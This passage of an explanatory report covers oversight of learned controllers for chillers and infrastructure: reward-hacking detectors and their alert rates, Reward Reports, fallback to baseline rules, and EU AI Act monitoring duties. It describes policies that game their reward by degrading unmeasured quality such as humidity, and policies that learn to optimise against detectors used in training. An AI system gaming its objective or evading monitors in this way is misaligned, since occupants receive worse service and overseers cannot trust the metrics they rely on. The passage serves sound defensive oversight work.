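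Another detector uses only actions. It learns which sequences of three actions are common in normal behaviour and flags episodes with too many unusual ones. On the category of reward hacking it targets, its precision was 77.6% and its recall 81.2%. The detector could work without a humidity sensor, but it detects unusual behaviour rather than worse service.

Precision would probably be lower in ordinary operation, where reward hacking may be less common. The experts found hacking in 21.3% of the labelled episodes, which, with the other published figures, implies that the detector raised alerts in about 6% of episodes without hacking. If only 1% of episodes involved hacking and the detector's error rates stayed the same, only about one alert in eight would be correct, and staff might soon start ignoring the alerts.

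Adding a detector's score to the reward causes the same problem as adding an oversight metric. Pan and colleagues suggest using detectors in training to remove unwanted behaviour, but warn that the policy would then optimise against them. Operators who train with a detector should keep a second, different detector out of training.

### Recording assumptions in a Reward Report

A check is easier to neglect if nobody has written down why it exists. Gilbert and colleagues' Reward Report is a document that the people responsible for a learned system keep updating after the system is deployed. Its six sections cover system details, the intent of the optimisation, the institutions and people affected, implementation, evaluation and maintenance. The table gives invented entries for a chiller plant under some of the report's headings.

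| Heading | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Performance metrics | Plant energy, with limits on supply water temperature and flow |
| Oversight metrics | Humidity in 20 rooms, complaints, energy used by air-handling fans |
| Known failure modes | Warmer water can leave rooms damp without breaking a limit |
| Measurement details | Supply-pipe sensor calibrated every six months |
| Recourse | Any tenant can ask for an inspection within two days |
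| Update triggers | Average humidity above 60% for three days, or a change in a room's use |
| Changelog | Maximum water temperature raised from 44 to 45°F in May after a humidity check |

Gilbert and colleagues ask designers to explain why each oversight metric is not part of the reward and why somebody must monitor it. A manager who wrote that humidity was left out because the building has no sensors would at least have identified the gap. The changelog may be even more useful after a few years. If complaints rise in June, the staff can see that an engineer raised the water limit in May, even if that engineer has left.

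An update trigger is an event that requires people to revisit the report before the next scheduled review. It can be a metric crossing a threshold or a request from a group with the power to demand an audit. Such requests matter for quality dimensions that nobody listed, because tenants can ask for an inspection before anyone has defined a threshold.

Gilbert and colleagues give example reports for a chatbot, a game-playing system, film recommendations and traffic control. These examples illustrate what a report can contain, but they don't test whether writing one prevents harm. A designer who has never thought of humidity can fill in every heading without mentioning it. Asking a plant operator and a few occupants to read the draft would probably help more than adding another heading.

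### Returning to the baseline controller

A trigger should lead to an action, and one of the safest is to return control to the baseline controller while people investigate. A fallback rule that does this can respond to weaker evidence than an override, which reacts when a reading crosses a known limit. The evidence might be a cluster of complaints or a missing calibration, and the rule can keep the baseline in control for days.

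The threshold has to balance false alarms against delay. In the complaint example, the baseline is an average of 14 complaints a week. Suppose the building returns to the old rules after any week with at least 24. If complaints are independent and stay at the baseline rate, this would happen by chance about once every two years. If the true rate rose to 17.5 a week, complaints would take about 12 weeks on average to reach the threshold. If it rose to 35 a week, they would almost certainly reach it in the first week. A simple complaint threshold therefore works well against a sudden, severe decline but is slow to detect a moderate one.

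People can also use their own judgement. In the data-centre system that Zhang and colleagues describe, an expert who doubts a proposed action after seeing its simulated effects can change it or choose a more conservative policy from a stored collection. The system can log these decisions, and engineers can use them to improve later checks. For example, a note such as "rejected because the air would be too damp" could lead them to add humidity to the qualities they measure.

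The fallback works only if staff maintain it. After two years with a learned controller, the old rules may refer to a removed sensor or outdated opening hours. Engineers should test the handover regularly, including on a hot day when the building is full. The baseline may also have faults, so engineers who return to it should compare the two controllers rather than assume the old service was better.

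Scheduled baseline days can both test the fallback and provide a continuing comparison. If the old rules run on one randomly chosen day in ten, the operator keeps about 90% of the savings. After a year, the operator would have only about an even chance of detecting the rise from 2 to 2.5 complaints a day, and reaching an 80% chance would take nearly two years. With humidity loggers, a much shorter period would be enough.

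### What EU law requires

Most of these checks are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act will make some forms of monitoring compulsory for high-risk systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, in road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity (Annex III). Providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation, enable event logging and human oversight, meet requirements for accuracy and robustness, and monitor performance after sale. Organisations that use the systems must monitor their operation, keep the logs and assign competent people to oversee them.

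Those duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but amendments that came into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI safety components in products covered by EU safety law, such as lifts, the date is 2 August 2028. The agreed text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) also requires the European Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

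Systems on the market before the relevant date can benefit from a grace period. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit can keep selling the same type and model without new obligations as long as the design stays unchanged. A significant design change ends the exemption. This wording leaves unclear how much a controller can change through nightly retraining before the exemption ends.

An efficiency controller can be a safety component, but its efficiency function alone does not make it one. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or service efficiency from the first criterion, but they can still qualify under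 the second. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that AI which only optimises performance will not automatically face high-risk duties if its failure poses no health or safety risk.

The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* illustrates the second route with a system that controls a lift's doors. The system's purpose may be efficiency, but it counts as a safety component because a malfunction could injure someone. A system that optimises irrigation does not count, because the Commission considers that its failure would not endanger health, safety or property. These examples concern regulated products, so they are only a guide to how authorities may treat infrastructure under Annex III.

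By the same reasoning, a controller that can switch transmission lines would probably count, since a malfunction could black out a hospital. A controller for a district heating network might count because people could lose heating in winter. An ordinary office chiller probably falls outside the infrastructure category, since it doesn't supply any of the listed services. Data-centre cooling and base-station sleep control are harder to classify. Their classification may depend on whether a failure could damage equipment or block emergency calls, and on what independent protections exist.

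A controller that counts as a safety component can still reduce service quality without creating the kind of danger that the definition covers. It may slow one household's data or make an office clammy without failing or malfunctioning. The Commission also gives quality-of-service monitoring as an example of a function that is not in itself a safety function. Tenants and customers who want protection against such a decline will usually need it in a contract or in the rules for their sector.
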